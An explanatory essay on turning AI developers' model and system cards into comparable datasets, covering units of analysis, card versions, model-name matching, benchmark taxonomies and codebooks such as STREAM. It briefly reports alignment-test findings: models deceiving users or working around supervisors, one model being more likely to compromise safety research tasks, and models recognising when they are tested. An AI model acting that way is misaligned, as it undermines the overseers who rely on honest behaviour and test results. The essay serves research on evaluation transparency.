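# Building Comparable Datasets from AI Companies' Model Cards

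## What model cards report and why they are hard to compare

A model card is a public document in which an AI developer describes how it tested a model, the model's limits and its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs system cards, and other developers publish model reports, all of which are model cards in the broad sense. Developers usually publish the card when they release the model, and they run most of the tests themselves, so the cards are the main evidence outsiders have on how the industry checks its models for danger. The cards are hard to compare because each company chooses which tests to run, how to report them and what to leave out, and any two cards may have few numbers in common.

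### From a two-page record to the system card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the name and proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. Its authors, most of them at Google, presented it at a conference in January 2019. They were concerned that models make more errors for some groups of people than for others. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Users learned of these faults only after the products were in use. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to publish a model's performance for each group (age, sex, skin type and combinations of these), along with its intended uses. They suggested nine sections, from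 "Model Details" to "Caveats and Recommendations", and included two examples, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

Model cards were meant to make comparison possible from the start. Mitchell and colleagues pointed to the electronics industry, where a component's datasheet gives its performance under different test conditions, and hoped that buyers of AI models could one day choose between candidates in the same way. But they also let developers tailor the card's sections to the model and the audience. This flexibility does little to hinder comparison of smile detectors, which have only one task to test, but it makes general-purpose language models much harder to compare because developers can choose from hundreds of possible tests. Safety evaluations now fill most cards, but *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original template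 has no dedicated structure for them, although it includes ethical considerations.

The term "system card" has a separate origin, which *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces to Meta. Meta's researchers argued that risk arises in the whole product, including its data and interface, and that a document about the model alone misses it. Meta's own system cards explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank posts, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the name for long technical reports on testing new models. Microsoft puts similar material into "transparency notes", so a document's title does not reliably indicate its contents.

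*AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), compared several model cards and criticized how widely their disclosures varied, though the cards often cited the 2019 template. Meta had listed the sources of LLaMA's training data and the percentage from each, but described LLaMA 2's data only as a new mix of publicly available sources. OpenAI had declined to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware or training method. NTIA objected both to the missing information and to the fact that readers could not tell whether a gap came from an executive's decision or from something about the system itself.

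The documents have since become much longer. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives the length of Anthropic's card for those two models, released in June 2026, as 319 pages.

### What a card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is fairly typical of current model cards. The two names refer to one model released with two levels of safeguards, and the card covers tests in seven areas. OpenAI's and Google's cards cover many of the same topics, but in a different order and under different headings.

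Much of any model card consists of results on capability benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, such as several hundred programming problems that each count as solved if the model's code runs correctly. The benchmarks Anthropic reports cover software engineering, mathematics, office work, healthcare and the life sciences. A score means little without its test conditions, which include everything about the test run that can affect the score: the model version, the prompts, the tools available, the number of attempts, the limit on output length, and whether safeguards were on. Anthropic takes most of its figures for rival models from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards, so even a single table can mix test conditions.

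Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or whether it could take over AI research from people. Developers tie these tests to a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Companies define these thresholds differently, and nobody has published a table for converting one company's levels into another's. Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological risk, CB-1, applies to a model that could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The second, CB-2, applies to a model that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. OpenAI uses the levels "High" and "Critical". Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines "Critical" in cybersecurity as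 the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Model cards also report tests of how the model handles people who want to misuse it. A refusal test measures how often the model declines harmful requests, and usually also how often it wrongly declines harmless ones. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around the model's training to refuse. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material the model reads while working, such as a web page. Test conditions affect these results at least as much as they affect benchmark scores. OpenAI runs its main refusal and jailbreak tests without the finished product's filters, and builds some of the test sets from cases that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates are very different from what an ordinary user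 would encounter.

The number of attempts alone can greatly change a result. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attacks. A model that resists each attack with probability 0.99, independently of the others, would pass 99% of the time when *n* is 1 but only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) when *n* is 100.

Alignment tests check whether a model deceives users, exceeds its permissions or works around the people supervising it, all of its own accord. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In an automated audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5, both recent Anthropic models. Each result only compares models from the same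 company, and the two tests share no common scale. OpenAI also cautions that a model may recognise when it is being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Most cards from the largest developers also include some outside testing. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, examined Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, and the security company Gray Swan worked with OpenAI on prompt injection. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent testing for weapons-related risks, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Evidence is first-party when the model's developer reports it and third-party when someone else does. METR's findings in Anthropic's card are a mix of the two, because METR ran the tests but Anthropic chose which findings to include and how to word them. A dataset therefore needs to record both who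 ran each test and who reported it.

Finally, model cards report the release decision, in which the developer judges which thresholds the model has reached and which safeguards it needs. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity and released it with stronger protections. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It is often hard to follow how a developer got from the scores to its verdict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a close reading of the card for the next version, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that that model had not reached CB-2, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell how much higher the scores would have had to be. The verdict is worth recording as the company's judgement because the scores alone do not determine it.

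### Twenty-two cards, 476,000 words

In September 2026, after four large companies released new models in one week, three writers for the newsletter Free Systems tried to condense model cards into something the size of a trading card. For *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words, or roughly 21,600 words each. They also give an average of 30,700 words, but only for the documents they class as system cards, which can be at most fifteen of the 22 given the total word count. The collection has since grown to 28 cards from nine developers, listed on Free Systems' website *Model Cards*. Nine are from OpenAI and seven from Anthropic, but only one each from xAI, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, so any average over the collection mostly reflects two companies.

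Differences in content make model cards harder to compare than differences in length do. Some developers report dozens of quantitative tests and others a handful, and the tests often differ. Campsie and colleagues found that even companies using the same benchmark may run different subsets of the tasks, let the model reason for different lengths of time, or surround it with different software. Extensive documentation also goes back further for some developers than for others. Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, was xAI's first Grok model with extensive documentation, so there is no comparable record for earlier Grok models.

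Benchmarks also become less useful once most models score close to the maximum. Developers then switch to a harder test, which breaks the series. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests for this reason. Campsie and colleagues add that differences near the maximum become hard to interpret, which is a fair warning but not always true. On one of OpenAI's newer prompt-injection tests, the change looks small when measured by the share of attacks that the model withstood, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. It looks much larger when measured by the share that got through, which fell eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

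Scores are hard to compare even between one company's own cards. OpenAI warns readers of the Astra card that its scores are generally not directly comparable with those in earlier cards, because the company's policies, graders and datasets change over time. A card can also change after publication. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it found that it had set up the original test incorrectly.

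### Presence, quality and result

If a developer reports in a model card only that its model solved 12% of a set of hacking exercises, a dataset can record three things about this disclosure. The first is presence, meaning whether the developer disclosed a cyber test, which it did. The second is quality, meaning how fully the developer documented the test, which is poor here because the developer gives no information about tools, attempts or safeguards. The third is the result, a low score.

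It matters to separate whether a test was run, what the result was, and how well the developer disclosed it, because a low score on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring only if the test was serious. A capable model may solve only 12% of the tasks if it has no tools and a single attempt. Someone who records only that the test was run would give the developer full credit for testing, and someone who records only the result would conclude that the model is harmless. The poor disclosure is the reason to doubt both conclusions.

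*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the Norwegian research institute Simula, set out to judge Anthropic's reporting and not its models. It credits Anthropic with giving more information than OpenAI or Google about comparisons with competitors' models and about "contamination", where test questions have leaked into the training data. Simula also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark scores, because these depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or on very large computing budgets. Anthropic's card included a bad result from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula complained that Anthropic had placed this result beneath a reassuring headline. Marking companies down for every bad result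 in their cards would encourage them to leave such results out.

Model cards also report some results as judgments rather than just numbers. Anthropic tested the ability to run online influence campaigns in a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safety training, and the model scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and its human targets were simulated. A dataset that recorded only a score, or only "passed" or "failed", would misstate that finding.

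Outsiders mostly use model cards to answer three questions, and each needs different data. To learn which companies test for which dangers, researchers only need to record whether each company reports a test for each danger, using the same list for all companies. To learn whether reporting is improving, they need to rate the quality of cards from different dates by the same rules. To learn whether models are getting safer, they need test results that are documented well enough to show that the test conditions matched. People most want an answer to this last question, but it has the least usable data because companies must both disclose a result and describe it adequately.

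One answer can also be favourable and another unfavourable. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026 and stated in the overview of its card that it had seen the models' resistance to jailbreaks get worse and had adjusted their refusals in response. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised OpenAI for reporting this plainly. The passage reflects well on the quality of OpenAI's reporting but badly on the safety of its models.

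## What one row of the dataset stands for

Researchers who turn model cards into a table have to decide early what each row stands for, which statisticians call the unit of analysis. A row could stand for a company, a document, or a single test result. It could also stand for a model release, meaning a named model that people can use from a certain date, or for a model version, since developers often update a model without renaming it. The same facts can produce a headline figure of 25% or 75% depending on this choice.

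### One card, three models and two revisions

Suppose that company A issues one card for three models and later revises its wording twice without changing any scores. It ran ten tests on each model, plus a hacking test on only the largest. Company B has one model and issues one card for it, which reports ten tests but no hacking test and is never revised. The table gives the number of rows under each unit and the share that include a hacking test.

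| Unit | Rows for A | Rows for B | Rows with a hacking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Model release | 3 | 1 | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Model version | 3 | 1 | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Card | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Card version | 3 | 1 | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Single test result | 31 | 10 | 1 of 41 (2%) |

Someone who wants to know whether companies test for hacking at all should use the 50% figure, and someone choosing a model should use the 25% figure. The 75% figure is hard to defend as a measure of anything, since A gets more weight than B only because it edited the text of its card. Test results can be overcounted in a similar way. A researcher who copies every result from every version of A's card gets 93 rows instead of 31, and A then counts three times as much in any average.

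OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a real and messier case. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models: Sol, the flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI wrote an early version of the card for a limited preview in June, published a fuller one on 9 July and added new test results on 3 August. Three days later it issued a separate card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), for new versions of Sol and Luna that it was releasing in ChatGPT under the old names. It kept the July versions in Codex, its coding tool. Within six weeks, OpenAI had produced three model names, at least five model versions, two cards and at least four versions of those cards.

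A model's name does not identify which version of it OpenAI tested. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, the July version of Sol scored 60.5 and the August version scored 54.0. A table with one row per name would make Sol seem to have lost 6.5 points in a month, although the versions differ and OpenAI may have let them reason for different lengths of time. GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier ChatGPT model, also changed under one name. On a test about gore, the share of its answers that stayed within policy rose from 0.604 in the original version to 0.797 after an update in May and 0.827 after another in June. OpenAI also warns that the scores it prints for older models as comparisons come from recent versions of those models and may differ from the scores in the models' own cards. Each result therefore needs labels for the model version tested and the document that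 reported it.

A single row for GPT-5.6 would also hide differences between the three models. On a prompt-injection test that used search results and tool output, Terra scored 0.946, ahead of the flagship Sol at 0.910 and Luna at 0.897. OpenAI forecast how often Sol would produce forbidden content in everyday use, but made no such forecast for Terra or Luna. In the August card, OpenAI wrote that Sol and Luna matched their predecessors on prompt injection, but printed a figure only for Sol.

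The safest design is for each row to hold one test result for one model version, as reported in one version of one document. Researchers can then group the results by model or company, which they could not do in reverse if the dataset stored only company-level scores.

### Releases that have no card

A model without a card has no results to record, so it never appears in a table of test results. Researchers need a second table that lists every release they mean to study, whether or not it has a card. Survey statisticians call such a list a sampling frame, and they draw it up before looking at which items have data. Without it, researchers can't compute the share of releases that came with a card, because they don't know the total.

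The trading-card collection from Free Systems was not meant as a survey, and it can't be used to answer that question because it includes only models that have a model card. It is also inconsistent about what counts as an entry. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have separate entries, although Anthropic documented them in one card. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also share a card, but only Fable 5 has an entry. Sol is the only one of the three GPT-5.6 models that appears. The 28 entries therefore rest on at most 27 documents and omit at least three models that those documents cover.

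People can disagree about what counts as a release. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, but published a card only for Thinking. The essay *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous tasks, including biological research. As far as its authors could tell, OpenAI had run no safety tests on Pro. They later added that OpenAI's Pro models had lacked cards since at least o3-pro.

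In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with a setting that uses more computing power on each answer by working in parallel. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's and tests Pro separately where the setting could materially change the risk. If that reasoning also holds for GPT-5.4, the card for the March release covers Pro as well, but counting Pro as its own release would mean that half of the models released that day had no card.

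Pro should probably have its own row. OpenAI sells it under a separate name and tests it separately in some cases, which implies that the setting can matter. Another column can record that Pro shares its underlying model with GPT-5.4 Thinking, so readers who accept OpenAI's argument can merge the two rows and recompute the figures.

A frame should not depend on how companies classify their own models. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, a spokesperson said that it would get no separate card because it was "not a frontier model". A frame limited to what developers call frontier models would omit GPT-4.1, so the statistics would not count its missing card. Researchers can avoid this by fixing their own rule in advance, such as including every text model that a listed company offered to the public between two dates. They can then fill the frame from product announcements and price lists,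 which exist whether or not the company writes a card.

### Late cards and revised cards

Companies sometimes release a model before publishing its card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without one. Google published a card afterwards, so a dataset would mark the card as missing if compiled on 9 April but as present if compiled after the card came out. To make releases comparable, researchers can record the dates of the model and its first card, then check whether each release had a card on launch day and, say, thirty days later.

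That calculation needs a release date, and many models have more than one. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro a preview, and Bankston suggested that the company might now hold back its test results until a model reaches all users. Under such a policy, a card that is on time for the general launch could be weeks late when measured from the preview. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced limited access on 26 June, thirteen days before the July card. A dataset should record both dates, because outsiders can already use and misuse a model during a preview.

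When a developer revises a card, the new text often replaces the old at the same web address. The preview version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card opens with a list of the five most important things to know, and the July version lists six. On 3 August, OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. Two careful readers could disagree about whether the card includes GPT-Red results because one used the July PDF and the other used the updated web page in August.

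OpenAI keeps a change log for the card, but the log does not preserve the earlier text, so researchers need to save a dated copy of every version and note which copy each value came from. The first version shows what a company disclosed when people began using the model. The latest version is usually better evidence about the model itself because it includes corrections, such as the HealthBench scores that OpenAI revised for GPT-6 Astra.

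### One model under many names

To combine documents, researchers have to recognise the same model across them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that appears as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources. Software can easily remove the differences in capitals, spaces and company names. The suffix "0613" is harder to handle because it marks one dated version, while "gpt-4" can mean any of them. Merging the names works for a researcher who wants all the results on GPT-4, but not for one studying whether GPT-4 changed.

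Some matches require knowing the products. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also calls the model "gpt-5.4-thinking", while software developers access it as "gpt-5.4", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*. A rule that deletes the word "thinking" would match these names correctly. The same rule could cause errors with the previous generation, because GPT-5 came as two main models, gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. A table in the GPT-5 card pairs each new model with its predecessor, gpt-5-thinking with o3 and gpt-5-main with GPT-4o. Researchers who follow a product line over time need such a table because they could not work out these pairs from the names.

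Poor matching of model names distorts even simple counts. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public repository of AI test results that the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, opened in February 2026. By May it held about 230,000 results, 71% of them from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers. In the list of the most tested models, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" is seventh with 610 runs and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" is eighth with 604. Combined, they would be second with 1,214, just ahead of GPT-4 with 1,211. The list also includes an entry called "Human" for the scores of human test-takers.

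These duplicates are deliberate. Each record in the repository describes one test run, including who ran it, on which model, with what settings and with what result. In EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a collection of comments on the format, a reviewer asked whether runs of the same model with different settings should share an identifier. The answer was that every run gets its own. Software flags likely duplicates but accepts them, and whoever analyses the data decides which ones to merge. The maintainers also don't plan to overwrite records. They correct a record by adding a new one and linking it to the old one.

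The repository keeps conflicting scores that a tidier database would discard. For example, it lists both 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The scores differ because the researchers who reported them used different testing software. The drawback of this approach is that the repository's total of 22,235 models is actually a count of model names.

### 101,955 results in one table

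Reuel and colleagues built a layer on top of this repository to merge the names and check how well each result is documented. Their project is separate from the similarly named *EvalCards*. They took the test runs from Every Eval Ever and details such as release dates from public catalogues of models. The benchmark descriptions came from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a system that uses a language model to write them from papers and data repositories. In June 2026 their table held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Merging names explains only part of the drop from 22,235 models, since the table also has fewer than half as many results.

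The software first splits each record into rows with one score each. One record from HELM, a testing suite developed at Stanford, held GPT-4o's scores on five benchmarks and their mean, so it became six rows. The software marked the mean as a summary to keep it out of later averages. It then checks every name against a list of known aliases. If a name has no match, the software tries again after removing differences in spelling, and then after stripping a few known suffixes. Names that still have no match stay in the table for a person to review. The software also keeps the original spelling and any version date in the row, so an analyst can undo a merge.

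The team checked a sample of 200 names of each kind by hand. The software handled 98.3% of model names correctly, 86.7% of metrics and only 77.4% of benchmarks. It could do worse on new data, because the team refined the software's rules on the same collection it sampled from. Benchmark errors also distort later results. If the software merges two different benchmarks, their scores seem to conflict, and if it splits one benchmark in two, each half seems to have fewer independent reports than the whole benchmark has.

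Benchmarks are hard to match because a name like MATH can refer to several things. Reuel and colleagues therefore file each score under five levels:

- the family, a group of related benchmarks
- the composite, a published collection that combines several benchmarks (not every benchmark belongs to one)
- the benchmark itself
- the split, a part of the benchmark such as its algebra questions
- the metric, the rule that turns answers into a score

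For the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, the family is MATH and the composite is the collection run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The benchmark is MATH-500, the split is advanced mathematics and the metric is accuracy. These fields show that the claim concerns Artificial Analysis's run of MATH-500, not MATH as a whole.

The path identifies the test but not the run. Elsewhere in the study, the Artificial Analysis figure for GPT-5 on MATH-500 is 98.9%, perhaps because it averages over several settings of the model, while another site, LLM Stats, gives 84.7%. A dataset needs both the five levels, to identify the benchmark, and version labels, to identify the model.

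#### Missing settings

The study has three main findings, and each uses a different unit. For the first, a row is a triple: one model, one benchmark and one metric with its path. The software checks whether the record gives the two settings that anyone would need at a minimum to run the test again. These are the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests in which the model acts as an agent, it also looks for the surrounding software, the test plan and the limits on the run. With p equal to 1 for a setting that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the warning for an ordinary test is

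G = 1 − p(temperature) × p(maximum length),

so a single gap is enough to make G equal 1.

Of 50,461 triples, 48,698 (96.5%) had at least one gap. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. For these pairs, the developers' records contained on average 0.0% of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders' records. This comparison is fairer than one across the whole table because the developers and outsiders reported on the same models and benchmarks.

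The 96.5% figure still describes the records, not the original documents. If a developer printed the temperature in a footnote and the people or software collecting the score missed it, the setting counts as absent. The figure therefore combines settings that developers left out with settings that the collectors missed, and only rereading the sources would separate the two. On the other hand, the standard is lenient, because a record can pass without giving the hardware or the random seed, the starting number that makes a random process repeatable.

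#### Thin benchmark records

In the second finding, a row is a benchmark. Reuel and colleagues defined 28 items of documentation, such as a benchmark's purpose and limitations, and scored each benchmark by the average share of items filled in. The median score was 10.7%, or three of the 28 items.

That figure depends heavily on one source, Auto-BenchmarkCards, which had descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used on GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the rest 11%. Since two-thirds of all benchmarks had no description, the median fell among them. It reflects how few benchmarks Auto-BenchmarkCards had reached much more than how well their creators documented them. Each benchmark also counts equally, so one that a single group used once has the same weight as MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 5,079 results in the table and 26 of the 28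 items filled.

#### Two rates of disagreement

For the third finding, a row is a pair of one model and one benchmark. There were 49,865 pairs, and 98.2% had results from only one party, so readers had nothing to check those results against. The other 1.8% come to about 900 pairs. Reuel and colleagues call scores divergent when the gap between the highest and lowest exceeds 5% of the metric's full range:

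(highest score − lowest score) / (maximum possible − minimum possible) > 0.05.

They found divergence in 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairs with several parties, or about 65 pairs. They also found it in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%), where a group contains scores from at least two organisations for the same model on the same metric. One pair can include several groups if the organisations reported several metrics, so 65 pairs can yield 94 divergent groups.

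Each group belongs to a single pair, so at most 181 of the 900 pairs can have had comparable scores. The remaining 700 or more count as not divergent in the 7.2% only because they had no comparable scores. The study presents the two rates as equivalent, but the 51.9% is the better measure of how often organisations disagree when their scores can be compared. Neither rate can be extended to the 98.2% of pairs with one reporting party, because the models that several organisations choose to test are unlikely to be typical.

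The study also uses "party" inconsistently. Its formula groups reporters by type (first-party, third-party and collaborative), so two outside organisations would count as one party, but its examples compare individual organisations. The choice makes a large difference on MMLU-Pro, where 166 of 401 models had results from two or more organisations but only 12 had both first-party and third-party results.

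Some of the disagreement may come from matching models by name. In one of the study's examples, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face gives Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9% on MMLU-Pro, while the evaluation group Arcadia Impact gives it 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from one billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

The 5% threshold also doesn't adjust for chance variation. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each of 100 questions right. Two runs under identical conditions would differ by more than five points about 44% of the time, and the software would flag them. With 10,000 such questions this would almost never happen, but the threshold is the same. Groups with more reports are also more likely to be flagged, because the gap between the highest and lowest score tends to widen as scores are added.

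Finally, the table contains only the results that volunteers contributed or software could collect, so it is not a census of published results. It overrepresents English-language benchmarks and the most advanced models. The gaps matter most for safety, because many of the safety results in model cards come from companies' internal tests and may never have entered the repository. Only 0.8% of safety benchmark results came solely from the developer, compared with 15.1% of agentic benchmark results, but the low figure may not mean that outsiders check nearly all safety results.

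## Turning prose into codes

Once researchers have settled the rows, they have to fill in the columns, and much of the information they need is in a card's sentences rather than its tables. A developer may write that its graders "largely agreed" or that outside experts "gave input", and researchers have to turn each phrase into a value. The written rules for doing this form a codebook, and a coder is the person or language model that applies them. Two careful coders can read the same sentence differently, so researchers also need to measure how often their coders agree.

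### Writing the codebook

A codebook entry might cover whether anyone outside the company tested the model. It begins with a definition, in this case that people who do not work for the developer ran tests on the model before its release. It then lists what a card must include to meet the definition, such as who the testers were and what they tested. A positive example might read "METR gave the model 40 software tasks before launch". A borderline example might read "Outside experts advised us on the design of our tests", which coders should record as "no" because the experts may never have used the model. Borderline examples are the most useful part of the entry, since coders seldom disagree about clear cases. The entry should also specify whether contractors whom the developer pays to attack the model count as outside testers. Either ruling is defensible as long as every coder follows the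 same one.

Each item should record the answer to only one question. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, from the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of seven AI companies, puts biological and chemical tests under a single heading, "Bio + Chem". In the November edition, the institute noted that Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 concentrated on biological risks and left out chemical ones. A "yes" under the joint heading would have hidden the lack of chemical tests.

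*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed codebook for how developers report chemical and biological benchmarks. It uses concrete questions, such as whether a card describes the question-writers' experience in the field, rather than vague ones, such as whether it describes how the test was developed. Only information in the card itself counts, so if a benchmark's creators published human scores and the developer leaves them out of its card, the developer gets no credit for them. A codebook could instead accept anything the developer has made public, but a dataset can't mix the two rules because they give different answers.

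Before the main coding, several people code the same few cards separately and compare their answers. Where the answers differ, the researchers rewrite the rule or add another borderline example. McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two recent cards with a nearly final version of STREAM, then clarified its wording. They did not publish how often the five agreed.

Once the pilot stops turning up new disputes, the researchers freeze the codebook under a version number. If they loosened a rule halfway through, later cards would look better than earlier ones even if the companies had written the same things. They can still add items after the freeze, but changing an old one means recoding every card. The pilot cards shouldn't count towards the final test of agreement, because the researchers fitted the rules to them.

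### Yes or no, three levels or a number

An invented passage from a card shows what different kinds of code keep and what they lose:

> We gave the model 120 questions from a longer test of laboratory troubleshooting. Three biologists graded the answers and largely agreed with one another. The model scored 45% (95% confidence interval 36% to 54%).

The three-level codes in the table below follow STREAM, which gives each criterion a "minimum" list and a "full credit" list. A card satisfies a criterion (1 point) if it has everything on the minimum list and all or most of the full-credit list. It partially satisfies the criterion (0.5 points) if it has everything on the minimum list but not most of the full-credit list. A card that is missing anything on the minimum list earns 0 points.

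| What the coder looks for | Yes/no | Three levels | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many questions the model answered | Yes | Partial: no total for the longer test, no reason for the selection | 120 |
| Who graded the answers | Yes | Not satisfied: no employer given for the graders | 3 |
| Whether the graders agreed | Yes | Partial: no statistic | blank |
| How uncertain the score is | Yes | Partial: no number of test runs | 36% to 54% |
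| How people score on the same test | No | Not satisfied | blank |

Yes/no codes are the quickest to apply, but here they give four yeses out of five, the same score as a card that documented those four points in full. They are least reliable when the coder looks only for a heading. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) studied 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face and found risk sections in 64,116 of them. In 52,983 of those cards (about 83%), the section contained only the template's request for risk details. A code for the heading alone would count all 64,116 as yes.

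Three-level codes record some of the missing depth, but "partial" stands for a different gap in each row of the table. The level can also be misleading. In the row on graders, the developer disclosed their number and profession but not their employer, which is on STREAM's minimum list, so the card gets zero, as if the developer had written nothing. Coders may also dispute the row on uncertainty. Its full-credit list has two items, the number of runs and clearly legible figures, and the passage has only the figures. Half of a list is not "most" of it, but a generous coder could disagree. The half point for "partial" is a convention, since nobody has measured whether a partial disclosure is half as useful as a full one.

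Extracted numbers are the only codes that allow further calculation, such as confirming that an interval of 36% to 54% is about right for 120 questions. But they lose everything that the developer put into words. A model card that says "largely agreed" gets the same blank as one that doesn't mention agreement, and recording only "120" omits the fact that the developer picked those questions from a longer test.

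A finer scale for quality doesn't avoid these problems. For *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for software that writes model cards and similar documents about datasets, two doctoral students rated the quality of 100 cards from 1 to 5. They had detailed rubrics and practice examples, yet the correlation between their ratings was only 0.44, where 1 means that the ratings rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation could be 1 even if one student always rated cards a full point lower than the other.

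It is safer to break quality into small factual questions. STREAM's appendix does this by splitting each criterion into lettered elements, such as "states the number of graders", that a coder can mostly answer with yes or no. A dataset can store those answers, any numbers, and the sentence that supports each one, and a formula can then compute the three levels. Someone who thinks the graders' employer shouldn't matter can change the formula without rereading the cards.

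### Three cards from spring 2025

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. One group covers elicitation, which is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what the card should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | the danger the test bears on, a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | number of questions, who or what graded the answers |
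| Model elicitation | 3 | version tested, safeguards active, prompts and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | average or best score, uncertainty |
| Baseline performance | 5 | human scores, or a reason for having none |
| Results interpretation | 5 | conclusions, and what evidence would have changed them |

The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could meet all 28 criteria with a thorough description of a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe. A developer can withhold details that would help people who want to build weapons and still get credit if it shares them with an independent body that vouches for them in the card.

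In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the standard to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards partly because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025, so the results are weak evidence about companies that disclosed less.

For most benchmarks, two of the three analysts independently went through the elements of every criterion, noted the supporting text and wrote a short reason for the grade. All three then met to settle differences, usually by consensus and in a few cases by majority vote. For lack of time, only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini card, though all three discussed it afterwards. The analysts sent each company a summary and considered its objections before finalizing the grades. This step can catch passages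 the analysts overlooked, but a company has more reason to point out a grade that is too low than one that is too high.

Reed and colleagues count 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently because they merge alternatives that can't both apply, such as the separate questions for human and automatic grading. For each criterion, they took the best grade that any benchmark in any of the three cards achieved. By that measure, developers fully met eight criteria, partly met another eight and failed to meet seven. The 16 criteria that were at least partly met show what companies are able to publish, but no single card came close to meeting that many. The best-documented benchmark in Anthropic's card at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the best in Google's met 5 of 19. In OpenAI's card, one benchmark met 11 of 20 and another met 8 of 22. Because the method uses the best grade, adding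 more cards cannot lower the total, even if the average card gets worse.

The developers often left out different things. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Google gave confidence intervals without human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores without confidence intervals. None published a sample question from any benchmark, fully described its elicitation, or stated which results would have changed its conclusions. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual benchmarks, but Reed and colleagues wanted to know how results across benchmarks would combine to change the overall verdict.

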